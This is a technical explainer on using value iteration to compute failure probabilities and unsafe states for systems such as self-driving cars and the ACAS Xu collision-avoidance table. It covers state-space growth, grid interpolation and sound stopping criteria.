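# Exact value iteration for failure analysis: why it stops scaling and why it needs a simulator that can be set to any state

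## How value iteration answers questions about failure

Value iteration assigns a number to every state of a system, then repeatedly updates each number using the numbers of the states that can come next. Richard Bellman described the algorithm in 1957. It is best known in planning and reinforcement learning, where the number is the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state. Engineers who test safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance software, can instead use it to compute the probability that the system will crash if it runs from that state. The result is a table that gives this probability for every state. Building the table requires listing all the states and finding out what can follow each one, and for many realistic systems at least one of these tasks is infeasible.

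### A left turn, in pieces

A driving problem from *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) illustrates all the terms needed here. A self-driving car is waiting at a T-junction to turn left onto a two-lane road, where an approaching car has right of way. The driving program has to use the other car's speed and turn signal to determine whether there is time to cross.

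The engineers want to study the failures of the driving program, which is called the *system under test*. The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. Corso and colleagues described each car by its position along the lane, its speed, its lane, and whether its turn signal is on. A driver's intention to turn is also part of the state because it affects the next few seconds, even though it can't be observed from other cars.

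A *disturbance* is a random or adversarial input from the environment at one time step. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.18 seconds, and at each step the other driver did one of seven things. The driver behaved normally with probability 0.976, slowed down or sped up moderately with probability 0.01 each, and braked hard, accelerated hard, flipped the turn signal or changed their mind about turning with probability 0.001 each. Everything else was deterministic, so a state $s$ and a disturbance $x$ together determine the next state $s'$. The researchers chose these probabilities by hand because they lacked real driving data, so any failure probability computed from them is only as accurate as those choices.

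The *failure set* $E$ contains the states that count as failure, which here are all states in which the self-driving car has hit another vehicle. A run can also end safely, for instance when the car completes its turn. In one failure the researchers found, the other car sped up early in the run, which the driving program had not predicted, and the two cars collided.

Value iteration assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and input, not on how the system got there. Suppose the driving program keeps a timer of how long the other car has been signalling, but the engineers leave that timer out of the state. Two runs can then reach the same positions, speeds and signals with different timers, and one goes on to crash while the other doesn't, so the state no longer has a single failure probability. Adding the timer to the state restores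 the property but makes the list of states longer.

### How probable is failure?

The failure probability $v(s)$ is the probability that a run starting in state $s$ ends in the failure set. There are far too many paths from $s$ to a collision to compute it by adding up their probabilities. With seven possible disturbances per step, there are about 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty steps (3.6 seconds of driving).

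The way out is to group the paths by their first step, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, do in their derivation. Every path that begins with disturbance $x$ has probability $p(x \mid s)$ times the probability of whatever comes after, and what comes after is a path to failure from $s'$. By the Markov property, the total probability of those remainders is just $v(s')$. So:

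$$
v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the failure set} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a safe terminal state} \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The failure probability now is the weighted average of the failure probabilities one step later. Value iteration turns this equation into a procedure. It starts with a table that has 1 for every failure state and 0 for every other state. It then replaces each non-failure entry with the weighted sum on the bottom line, computed from the old entries. One such pass through the table is a *sweep*, and value iteration repeats sweeps until the numbers settle.

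The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose two cars have both stopped and will wait for each other forever. That state leads only to itself, so the bottom line of the equation becomes $v(s) = v(s)$, which any number satisfies. Ábrahám and colleagues set the value to 0 wherever failure is unreachable, after which the equation has exactly one solution. Starting the sweeps from 0 has the same effect, because the value for the two waiting cars then stays at 0.

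### Which failure is likeliest?

An engineer can't work out what to fix from a probability of 0.02 alone, so it helps to have one concrete sequence of events to replay, preferably a plausible one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that plausibility matters because in many domains some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment and leave you no escape. Since finding a collision is easy, they looked for the most probable path to failure, and used the idea to stress-test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

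The update rule changes in one place. Let $m(s)$ be the probability of the single likeliest path from $s$ to failure. It is again 1 in the failure set and 0 in safe terminal states, and otherwise

$$
m(s) = \max_x \; p(x \mid s)\, m(s').
$$

Finding the most likely path to failure uses a maximum in place of the sum. Taking the negative logarithm of each step's probability turns the product of probabilities along a path into a sum of step lengths. The most likely path to failure is then the shortest path in a graph, which ordinary route-finding algorithms can find.

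The probability of the likeliest single path to a target can badly understate the risk of reaching it, which is the sum over all paths. In a nine-state example from Ábrahám and colleagues, the probability of reaching the target from the start is 11/12, but the likeliest path has probability 1/4. The next three have probabilities 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so the top four add up to only 1/2. The rest is spread over infinitely many longer paths, most of them variations with an extra loop.

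The most likely path to failure can even belong to a less likely type of failure, a problem that *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes. Suppose a freak collision has probability 0.01, while a hundred nearly identical late-braking collisions each have probability 0.001. The freak collision is the most likely single path, but late braking is ten times as probable overall.

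### When is failure past preventing?

So far the driving program has been fixed, with its decisions included in the step from $s$ to $s'$. One can also ask whether any driving could avoid the collision. The control input $u$ (steering, braking) can then take any allowed value, and the disturbance $d$ is whatever the environment might do within stated bounds, with no probabilities assigned. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses this question by finding the states from which failure cannot be prevented, usually by solving an equation on a grid.

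The rule needs a margin $g(s)$ that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the discrete-time form given by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, it reads

$$
V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(f(s,u,d)\big) \Big\},
$$

where $f$ gives the next state. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the run will ever reach if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, some way of driving keeps the car out of the failure set forever. If it is negative, no controller can guarantee that.

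A car is moving at 3 metres per step towards a parked truck 4 metres away. In each step, the driver can reduce the speed by at most 1 metre per step, and the car then moves at its new speed. Braking as hard as possible, the car covers 2 metres, then 1, and stops 1 metre from the truck, so $V = 1$. Ice can carry the car one extra metre in any step in which it is still moving. In the worst case, the car then covers 3 metres, then 2, and hits the truck, so $V = -1$. Both cases start from the same state, well outside the failure set, but on ice no braking plan is sure to work.

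*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect, without disturbances, for a model car on a race track. As the car's speed rises, the region from which it can stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

The order of the max and the min matters. With the max outside, the controller commits first and the disturbance responds, which Oh and colleagues describe as an informational advantage for the disturbance. If the order were reversed, the driver would see each patch of ice before choosing how to brake, and more states might count as safe. The bounds on the disturbance matter at least as much. If the model allows other cars to do anything physically possible, it includes Lee's swerving driver, and a collision can't be ruled out on large parts of any two-way road.

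If the controller is fixed again, the max drops out and only the min remains. An engineer can then use the rule to determine whether the environment could force this particular system to fail.

### Five positions and a coin

A chain of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates all of this. Position 0 is failure, position 4 is safety, and a run stops when it reaches either. From positions 1, 2 and 3, the disturbance is a coin toss that moves the system one step left or right, with probability 1/2 each. For these positions, the failure-probability equation becomes $v(i) = \tfrac12 v(i-1) + \tfrac12 v(i+1)$.

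| | 0 (failure) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first sweep, only position 1 changes, because it is the only position next to failure. Its entry becomes half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5. In the second sweep, position 2's entry becomes half of that, or 0.25. In the third, position 3's entry becomes non-zero, and position 1's rises to half of 1 plus half of 0.25, which is 0.625. After $n$ sweeps, each entry is the probability of failing within $n$ steps. The entries therefore approach the true values from below, but this does not establish how many sweeps are enough.

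The limit at position 2 is 1/2, the average of 0.75 and 0.25, as it should be. Counting paths gives the same value. From position 2 there is one way to fail in two steps (probability 1/4), two ways in four steps (together 1/8), four ways in six steps (together 1/16), and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/2.

The other two rules give different pictures of the same chain:

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
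|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability (sum) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the likeliest path to failure (maximum) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Could an adversary force failure? (worst case) | yes | yes | yes |

The most likely path to failure always goes straight left. In the bottom row, an opponent replaces the coin and chooses the direction, so it can cause failure from any position by always moving left. If a controller chooses instead, with no opponent, it can prevent failure from all three positions. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so it treats positions 1 and 3 the same even though failure is three times as probable from position 1. However, its guarantee holds even when the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds.

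### What a table gives that runs do not

The obvious alternative is to simulate the system many times, sampling its random events, and count the crashes. In 1,000 plain simulated runs of the two-car left turn, Corso and colleagues saw about eight collisions. That gives a usable estimate of the overall rate but little information about which starting situations are dangerous. Rarer failures are harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that the failure probability from one particular start is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs from that start with no failures. A different start needs its own runs, except where runs from the two starts reach the same state.

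The table has an entry for every starting state, and rare failures take no more computation than common ones. This is because value iteration starts at the failure set, where the answer is already known, and carries it back one step per sweep to the states that lead there, whereas a simulated run starts from an ordinary state and reaches a failure only by chance. Corso and colleagues used an approximate table of this kind to steer their simulations towards collisions, which raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 0.008 to 0.167.

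The simulator still runs forward when value iteration works backward. To update the entry for $s$, the algorithm simulates one step from $s$ for each possible disturbance, looks up the entries for the resulting states, and writes their weighted sum into the entry for $s$. The two requirements come from this update.

**Every state must be listed.** The sweep visits the listed states one at a time, so a state missing from the list gets no value and can't affect the values of other states. Five positions are easy to list, but real positions and speeds are continuous and can't all be listed. Corso and colleagues therefore had to reduce each car's position and speed to 15 values each.

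**Value iteration needs the next step from every state on the list.** That step can come from a formula or from a black box, meaning a step function whose inner workings are unknown. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, include value iteration among the algorithms that work with a black box, though they add that it scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. But the black box must accept any state on the list as input, including states that no ordinary run would reach. To fill in the entry for a car halfway across the junction at 20 metres per second with its signal on, someone must either know the laws of motion or set the simulator to exactly that state and run it for 0.18 seconds.

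## How the number of states grows with each added variable

The list of states has one entry for every combination of values that the state variables can take. If a car's position can take 15 values and its speed can take 15, the list has 15 × 15 = 225 entries, because every position can occur with every speed. A third variable with 15 values makes it 3,375. In general, $d$ variables with $n$ values each give

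$$
N = n^d
$$

states. If the variables have different numbers of values, $N$ is the product of those numbers. Either way, a new variable multiplies the length of the list. If the driving program's timer has 15 possible readings, for example, adding it to the state makes the list fifteen times as long.

### The cost of one sweep

Value iteration stores one number per state. A double-precision number takes 8 bytes, so the table takes $8n^d$ bytes. With 100 values per variable, it grows like this:

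| Variables | States | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 80 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 TB |

A laptop can hold the table for four variables. The table for six would fill the memory of 250 laptops with 32 GB each.

The time for a sweep depends on how many entries the algorithm has to look up:

$$
\text{lookups per sweep} = N \times |X| \times k
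$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of disturbances and $k$ is the number of next states that each disturbance can lead to. In the driving simulation, where only the disturbances are random, $k$ is 1. At the other extreme, any state could follow any other, so $k = n^d$ and a sweep takes $n^{2d}|X|$ lookups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same figure for an exact sweep, with a decision-maker's actions in place of disturbances.

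With four variables of 100 values each, seven disturbances, and a computer that does a billion lookups per second, a sweep takes 0.7 seconds if each disturbance leads to one next state. It takes more than two years if every state can follow every other. Vehicles are close to the first case, since a car can't get far in 0.18 seconds, but the number of lookups grows exponentially with $d$ in both cases.

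The worst-case rule from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also requires trying every control option, which multiplies the amount of computation. If the engineer divides steering and braking into grids too, the number of options grows exponentially with the number of control inputs.

### Next states that fall between grid points

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that when a variable is continuous, the next state usually falls between grid points, so the table has no entry for it. The usual remedy is to interpolate by taking a weighted average of the entries at the corners of the surrounding grid cell.

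Suppose the grid has positions at 40 and 45 metres and speeds at 10 and 12 metres per second, and the simulator returns a car at 42 metres doing 10.5. The position is two fifths of the way along its interval, so the weights are 0.6 for 40 metres and 0.4 for 45. The speed is a quarter of the way along, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying them gives a weight for each corner:

| | 10 m/s | 12 m/s |
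|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 45 m | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the failure probabilities at these corners are 0.2 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.2 in the bottom row, the interpolated value is 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.2.

Interpolation needs four corners for two continuous variables, eight for three, and $2^d$ for $d$. With six variables, each disturbance requires 64 lookups instead of one, and with ten it requires 1,024. In the formula above, $k$ becomes $2^d$, so the sweep takes $(2n)^d|X|$ lookups. Discrete variables such as a turn signal need no interpolation and don't count towards $d$ here.

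One way to reduce the computation in the lookup is to cut each cell into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and use only the $d+1$ corners of the piece that contains the next state. Another is to take the nearest grid point and skip the averaging, as the value iteration code in *Hardware and Software Acceleration for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Bui, 2021) does. Using the nearest point takes one lookup in any number of dimensions, but it shifts the next state away from the simulator's result.

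A finer grid makes all of these lookups more accurate, but it has many more states. Halving the spacing along every axis doubles $n$, and $(2n)^d = 2^d n^d$, so the grid becomes $2^d$ times as large, which is a factor of 4 for two variables and 64 for six.

The race-track car of Wang and colleagues has five state variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million in all, with a position every 5 centimetres but only 13 speeds. One table of double-precision values takes 1.3 GB. Halving the spacing in every variable would increase the grid to 5.1 billion points and the table to 41 GB.

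The running time grows even faster than the number of states. Wang and colleagues note that a solver for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation must take shorter time steps on a finer grid, or the computation becomes unstable. Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of time steps, so the race-track car would have 32 times as many states and require 64 times as much work.

### Two names for the growth

*State-space explosion* is the rapid growth in the number of joint states when discrete components are combined, because their numbers of states multiply. Suppose the driving program has ten modules, and each one is starting, running, degraded or failed. The program then has $4^{10}$ joint states, or about a million. An eleventh module raises that to about four million.

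If an engineer grids each continuous variable with $n$ points, every added variable multiplies the number of states by $n$. Bellman named this growth the *curse of dimensionality* in the 1950s, in his work on dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration.

The ten modules have four modes each, which the engineer can't change, and a table of their joint states is exact. The engineer does choose how many speed values the table uses, so if the table gets too big, a coarser speed grid will shrink it but make it less accurate.

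Listing every state of a small discrete system is easy and gives very detailed answers. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied AI agents trained to walk to any chosen square of a board, and traced where the trained agent ends up from every starting square for every goal. This separated goals that fail because the agent never steps into them from a neighbouring square from goals that fail because agents starting far away get caught in a loop or stuck on another square. Dash used small boards, 8 × 8 or 12 × 12, because the analysis required listing every state. A 12 × 12 board has 144 states, and two more moving pieces would raise that to about 3 million (144³).

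### From one car to five

In the left-turn study, Corso and colleagues gave each car 15 positions, 15 speeds, 2 turn-signal settings and 2 lanes, which makes 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states per car. Two cars have 900² = 810,000 joint states. The researchers also studied a scene with five cars, for which the same grid would give 900⁵, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, joint states. Signals and lanes contribute a factor of 1,024 to that number, and the gridded positions and speeds contribute a factor of about 577 billion.

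The disturbances multiply as well. With seven per driver, four other drivers give 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step. The table below assumes 8 bytes per state, one lookup per combination and a billion lookups per second:

| Cars | States | Memory | Disturbance combinations | Time per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810,000 | 6.5 MB | 7 | 6 milliseconds |
| 3 | 729 million | 5.8 GB | 49 | 36 seconds |
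| 4 | 656 billion | 5.2 TB | 343 | 2.6 days |
| 5 | 590 trillion | 4.7 PB | 2,401 | 45 years |

Covering 3.6 seconds of five-car traffic takes twenty sweeps, or about 900 years. These times are too low because they leave out the time spent on interpolation and on running the simulator.

Gridding three cars would be slow on one machine but possible, so Corso and colleagues seem to overstate a little when they call gridding more than two vehicles intractable. Interpolating over six continuous variables would raise the sweep from 36 seconds to about 40 minutes. The simulator would also have to run 36 billion steps, which takes ten hours at one microsecond per step. Four cars would need a large cluster, and five are out of reach.

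Even these counts are low, because the four variables per car leave out whether the driver intends to turn. Adding a yes-or-no variable for this to each of the other cars would double the two-car list and make the five-car list 16 times as long.

The disturbance factor is easier to cut than the number of states. If the four drivers act independently, the chance that two or more of them do something unusual in the same step is about 0.3%. The other 99.7% of the probability belongs to 25 of the 2,401 combinations: the one in which every driver behaves normally, and the 24 in which a single driver does one of six unusual things. An engineer could keep only those 25, but that would exclude every crash that takes two simultaneous mistakes. When the failure probability is well below 1%, those crashes could be a large share of it.

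### A seven-variable table for aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, takes its advice from a table that engineers computed by dynamic programming. The table contains scores for possible manoeuvres instead of failure probabilities, but the computation needs the same list of states. When another aircraft comes near, the system looks up the current situation and advises the manoeuvre with the best score. The options are to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

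Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the state by seven variables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of values for each in the version they worked with:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 41 |
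| Direction of the other aircraft | 39 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 12 |
| Time until vertical separation is lost | 10 |
| Previous advice | 5 |

The product is 449 million states. The list includes the previous advice so that the system stays consistent from one second to the next.

For the version that Julian and colleagues worked with, dynamic programming first produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing grid points wherever the scores varied smoothly. That left 120 million points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB, which was still too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft. A table under about 120 MB would have been acceptable. Replacing those computers would have required a slow and expensive certification.

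Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the size of the thinned table. Its advice differed from the table's at 2% of the grid points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were a little rarer with the network (1.27 per 10,000 encounters) than with the table (1.55). The researchers attribute this to the table using the nearest grid point, while the network varies smoothly between points.

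The network was fifty times slower than a table lookup. Splitting it into 45 small networks, each covering one previous advice and one of nine intervals of the time variable, brought the speed back to that of the table. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) report in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the 45 networks take about 3 MB in total and are so complex that engineers have no proof that collisions cannot happen.

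An average error of 2% can conceal a much higher error rate in the states that call for a turn, because in most states the right advice is to carry on. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their own tables, separating the states by the table's advice. The networks agreed with the table 92–99% of the time when its advice was to carry on, but only 57–70% of the time when it called for a turn. If the networks were fitted to a different version of the table, that would explain part of the gap, but wrong advice is most dangerous in the states that call for a turn.

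Boniol and colleagues avoid the approximation by using a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. They make one diagram for each previous advice and write the other six variables as 30 binary digits. Each question is about one digit, and the last answer leads to the advice. The diagram merges branches that would continue identically. Most branches merge because large regions of the grid have the same advice. Reordering the questions also cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

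The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each of the five tables, and give exactly the same advice as the tables at every grid point. Some of the saving comes from keeping only the best advice and discarding the scores. Boniol and colleagues therefore consider about 94 MB per table the fair comparison, which still makes the diagrams 34 to 52 times smaller. Without the scores, the diagrams only work with one nearby aircraft, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each aircraft when there are several.

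Compressing the table reduces the storage it needs, but not the computation needed to fill it. Julian and colleagues needed 120 million finished entries to train their network, which remained from a table with about 21.6 billion points. Boniol and colleagues had to read every entry of the five tables to build their diagrams. Neither method would help when the table is too large to compute.

A second nearby aircraft adds its own distance, direction, heading, speed and time to loss of separation. On the 2026 grid, these five variables have 7.5 million combinations, so a table covering both aircraft would have 3.4 quadrillion states. Value iteration would have to compute the advice for these states before it could be compressed, though the advice for most of them might then compress very well.

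### How many dimensions are practical

A full grid is practical for up to about six continuous variables. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues put the limit at six on standard hardware and described higher dimensions as generally out of reach unless the system has special structure to exploit. Bui gave the same limit in 2021 for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

Bui reached six dimensions with a model of an underwater vehicle. The grid had 25 points per axis, or 244 million in total, and the computation took a day on a 16-thread desktop processor. An older MATLAB toolbox couldn't run it. Grid size only partly explains the long run time, since a five-dimensional test on a different system had 102 million points and finished in 7 seconds. Still, a seventh variable at the same resolution would bring the grid to 6.1 billion points. A single table would take 49 GB in double precision,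 more than the machine could hold.

Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because each grid point's update can run separately. *Numerical Hopf-Lax formulae for Hamilton-Jacobi equations on unstructured geometries* (2025) describes value iteration on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with 14,592 cores, using one thread for each point of a triangular mesh. Faster software also helps, sometimes more than the GPU does. On one pursuit game, *LevelSetPy* (2025) reports that its package achieved a speedup over the MATLAB toolbox of almost 92% with a GPU and 89% on an ordinary processor.

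The fastest recent results are for small grids. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a GPU solver that can recompute the unsafe states while a robot is moving. It solves a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis, or 924,000 cells, in 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per axis, the grid has 7.3 times as many cells, but the solver takes 0.22 seconds, over 13 times as long. Most of the extra increase comes from the shorter time steps that a finer grid requires. They say of their speedup that "we only move the constants", and they recommend other methods above four dimensions.

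A memory calculation shows why better hardware adds so few dimensions. With $n$ points per axis, a machine that can store $M$ values can handle

$$
d = \frac{\log M}{\log n}
$$

variables. At 25 points per axis, each further variable needs 25 times the memory. The H100 in the 2025 study has 94 GB, about three times as much as Bui's 32 GB computer, and that is worth a third of a dimension. It could hold one table for seven variables at this resolution, but an eighth would take 1.2 TB. GPUs aren't new to the field either. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, were already presenting a GPU toolbox, and they named the exponential cost as the main challenge.

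ACAS Xu could have seven variables because four of its axes have 12 values or fewer, including one that records only the previous advice. With 41 values on every axis, the 2026 grid would have 195 billion states instead of 449 million. A limit on the number of variables therefore assumes a typical number of values per axis, and using fewer values on some axes can raise that limit by one or two variables. That might be enough for the left turn with three cars, which has six continuous variables, but the left turn with five cars has ten.

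## How exact the answer is: stopping early and grid error

Even when a table fits in memory, the numbers in it can be wrong. "Exact" can mean three things here. The list of states is *complete* if it contains every state of the model. The values are *converged* if more sweeps would make no meaningful difference. The finite model is *faithful* if its answers match those of the real system, which is usually continuous. A computation can have any two of these properties without the third:

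| | Complete | Converged | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small discrete system, sweeps stopped too soon | yes | no | yes |
| Left turn with 15 positions and 15 speeds per car, swept until the values settle | yes | yes | no |
| Ten-module program, swept only over the states reachable from one start | no | yes | yes |

It can also have just one of these properties, as with a coarse grid after a single sweep, which is complete but neither converged nor faithful. In the last row, every value on the list is right because a run from that start never leaves the list, but the engineer learns nothing about other starts. The middle row also describes the ACAS Xu table, since a real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point.

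### Small changes can hide a large error

Value iteration usually stops when a sweep changes no entry by more than a small threshold, such as $10^{-6}$. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, a 2023 paper, points out that this rule is formally unsound because the values can still be far from correct when the sweeps stop.

Suppose a valve keeps working in each time step with probability $1-e$. Otherwise it jams, and it is equally likely to jam open, which counts as failure, or shut, which is safe. Its failure probability satisfies

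$$
v = (1-e)\,v + \tfrac{e}{2},
$$

so $v = 1/2$ for any $e$ above zero. The valve is certain to jam eventually, and half the time it jams open.

Now let $e = 10^{-6}$. The table starts at 0, and the first sweep raises the entry to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. That change is below the threshold, so value iteration stops and returns $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the failure probability, although the true probability is $1/2$.

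After $n$ sweeps the entry is $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-e)^n\big)$. It reaches 0.32 after a million sweeps and comes within $10^{-6}$ of the true value after 13 million. The remaining error is always about a million times the latest change, so the engineer would need a threshold of $10^{-12}$ for an accuracy of $10^{-6}$. To choose that threshold, the engineer must know how slowly the system moves, which is easy to work out for one valve but hard for a table with millions of states.

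Discounting avoids this trouble in many planning problems. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The remaining error is then at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the last sweep, which is 99 times that change when $\gamma = 0.99$. The failure probability has no discount, because a crash in an hour counts as much as a crash now.

*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that nobody knew a guaranteed stopping rule for this problem until a few years earlier, and that until then all model checkers (programs that verify properties of such systems) used the unsafe rule as a best effort.

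### Bounding the answer from both sides

Interval value iteration adds a second table that starts too high, with 0 for the safe terminal states and 1 for every other state. Both tables get the same updates. The entries of the first table rise, those of the second fall, and the true values lie between them. The algorithm stops when the two tables are close enough.

For the middle position of the five-position chain, the two tables contain 0.4995 and 0.5005 after 20 sweeps. The difference, 1/1024, is the probability that a run from the middle is still undecided after 20 coin tosses. For the valve, the tables contain 0.0000005 and 0.9999995 after one sweep, so the algorithm continues.

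Starting the upper table at 1 brings back the problem of the two cars that wait for each other forever. Their entry would stay at 1, and the gap would never close. The algorithm therefore first has to find the states from which failure is unreachable and set their values to 0. If a controller is making choices, the algorithm also has to merge groups of states in which the controller could stay forever.

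*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) uses the fact that the lower table is usually close to the true values when ordinary value iteration stops. It adds a small amount to the table's entries to guess an upper bound, then checks the guess with further updates. If a sweep raises no entry of the guess, the guess is an upper bound. For the valve, adding $10^{-6}$ to the first sweep's result gives $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Another sweep raises this to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the guess fails. A guess of 0.500001 would pass, because a sweep lowers it slightly.

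*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) splits the answer into the probability $p$ of failing within $k$ steps and the probability of failing later. A second computation finds the probability $r$ that the run is still undecided after $k$ steps. The valve has only one undecided state, so

$$
v = p + r\,v, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v = \frac{p}{1-r}.
$$

After one sweep, $p = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1-r = 10^{-6}$, so $p/(1-r) = 0.5$, which is the answer. With several undecided states, $p/(1-r)$ differs from state to state. Its smallest and largest values bound the failure probability of every undecided state, and these bounds tighten as $k$ grows.

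The valve example makes this method look better than it usually would, because the valve has only one undecided state. The interval method would need almost 14 million sweeps to bring its two tables within $10^{-6}$ of each other, and the optimistic method would need about 13 million before its guess passes the check. Both methods correct the false answer, but neither speeds up convergence.

The two-sided approach also extends to worst-case questions. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) applies it to games in which two opponents move at the same time, and each update requires solving a small game.

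### Guessing values to save sweeps

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the number of updates. The method guesses the value of one state, treats that state as an end state with the guessed value, and solves the rest of the system. It then updates the guessed state once. If the updated value is higher than the guess, so is the true value, and likewise if it is lower.

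For the valve, updating a guess of 0.4 gives 0.4000001, so the true value is above 0.4. Each guess can halve the remaining range, and twenty guesses narrow it to less than $10^{-6}$.

Value iteration can be slow even on a tiny table, so large savings are possible. Suppose a system's run can end only after 30 heads in a row, and any tails sends it back to the start. The system has about 30 states, but a run takes 2.1 billion tosses on average, so the interval method needs billions of sweeps. Chatterjee and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of updates needed by all the earlier variants grows exponentially with the number of states.

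Their remedy is to cut long chains in the middle. They sort the states into levels by the number of steps to the nearest end state, then guess the values in a level with few states about halfway along. Repeating this cut leaves at most $\sqrt{|S|}$ levels, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and requires guessing the values of at most $9\sqrt{|S|}$ states. A system with 10,000 states would have at most 100 levels and 900 guessed states. The number of updates then grows roughly exponentially in $\sqrt{|S|}$ instead of $|S|$. The guarantee covers systems without a controller that makes choices. Whether an equally efficient preparation exists for systems with a controller is an open question.

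The practical version guesses fewer states. Chatterjee and colleagues ran it on a public collection of 636 benchmark instances and analysed the 474 that every method solved within 600 seconds:

| Instances | Result |
|---|---|
| 170 | Every method took at most 0.1 seconds |
| 135 | The fastest and slowest methods were within 10% of each other |
| 83 | One of the earlier methods was fastest |
| 86 | Guessing was fastest |

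In the last group, guessing was on average 1.33 times as fast as the interval method, 1.28 times as fast as the sound method and 2.71 times as fast as the optimistic one. In the group where guessing lost, the sound method was 1.16 times as fast as guessing, and the other two were about as fast as guessing. Sorting the instances by winner exaggerates both advantages. Guessing seems to help on some systems and slow others only slightly, but it made no practical difference on 305 of the 474 instances. On the hardest instances, which at least one method failed to solve, the sound method solved seven, the optimistic method six, and the interval and guessing methods three each.

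If the system is fixed, the failure-probability equations are linear, so a linear solver can find the answer directly, without sweeps, as the algebra did for the valve. With a controller, linear programming finds the answer in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that value iteration remains the usual choice because its memory use is only proportional to the size of the system, and because it works with compressed tables.

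### From cell size to error

All these methods find the right answer for the finite model. If that model is a grid approximation of a continuous system, its values can converge fully and still be wrong for the continuous system.

Bounding the grid error requires a limit on how fast the value changes across states, called a *Lipschitz* bound. Suppose the failure probability changes by at most 0.02 per metre, and the table stores one value for each 5-metre-wide cell. Every position in a cell is within 2.5 metres of its centre, so using the centre's value causes an error of at most 0.05.

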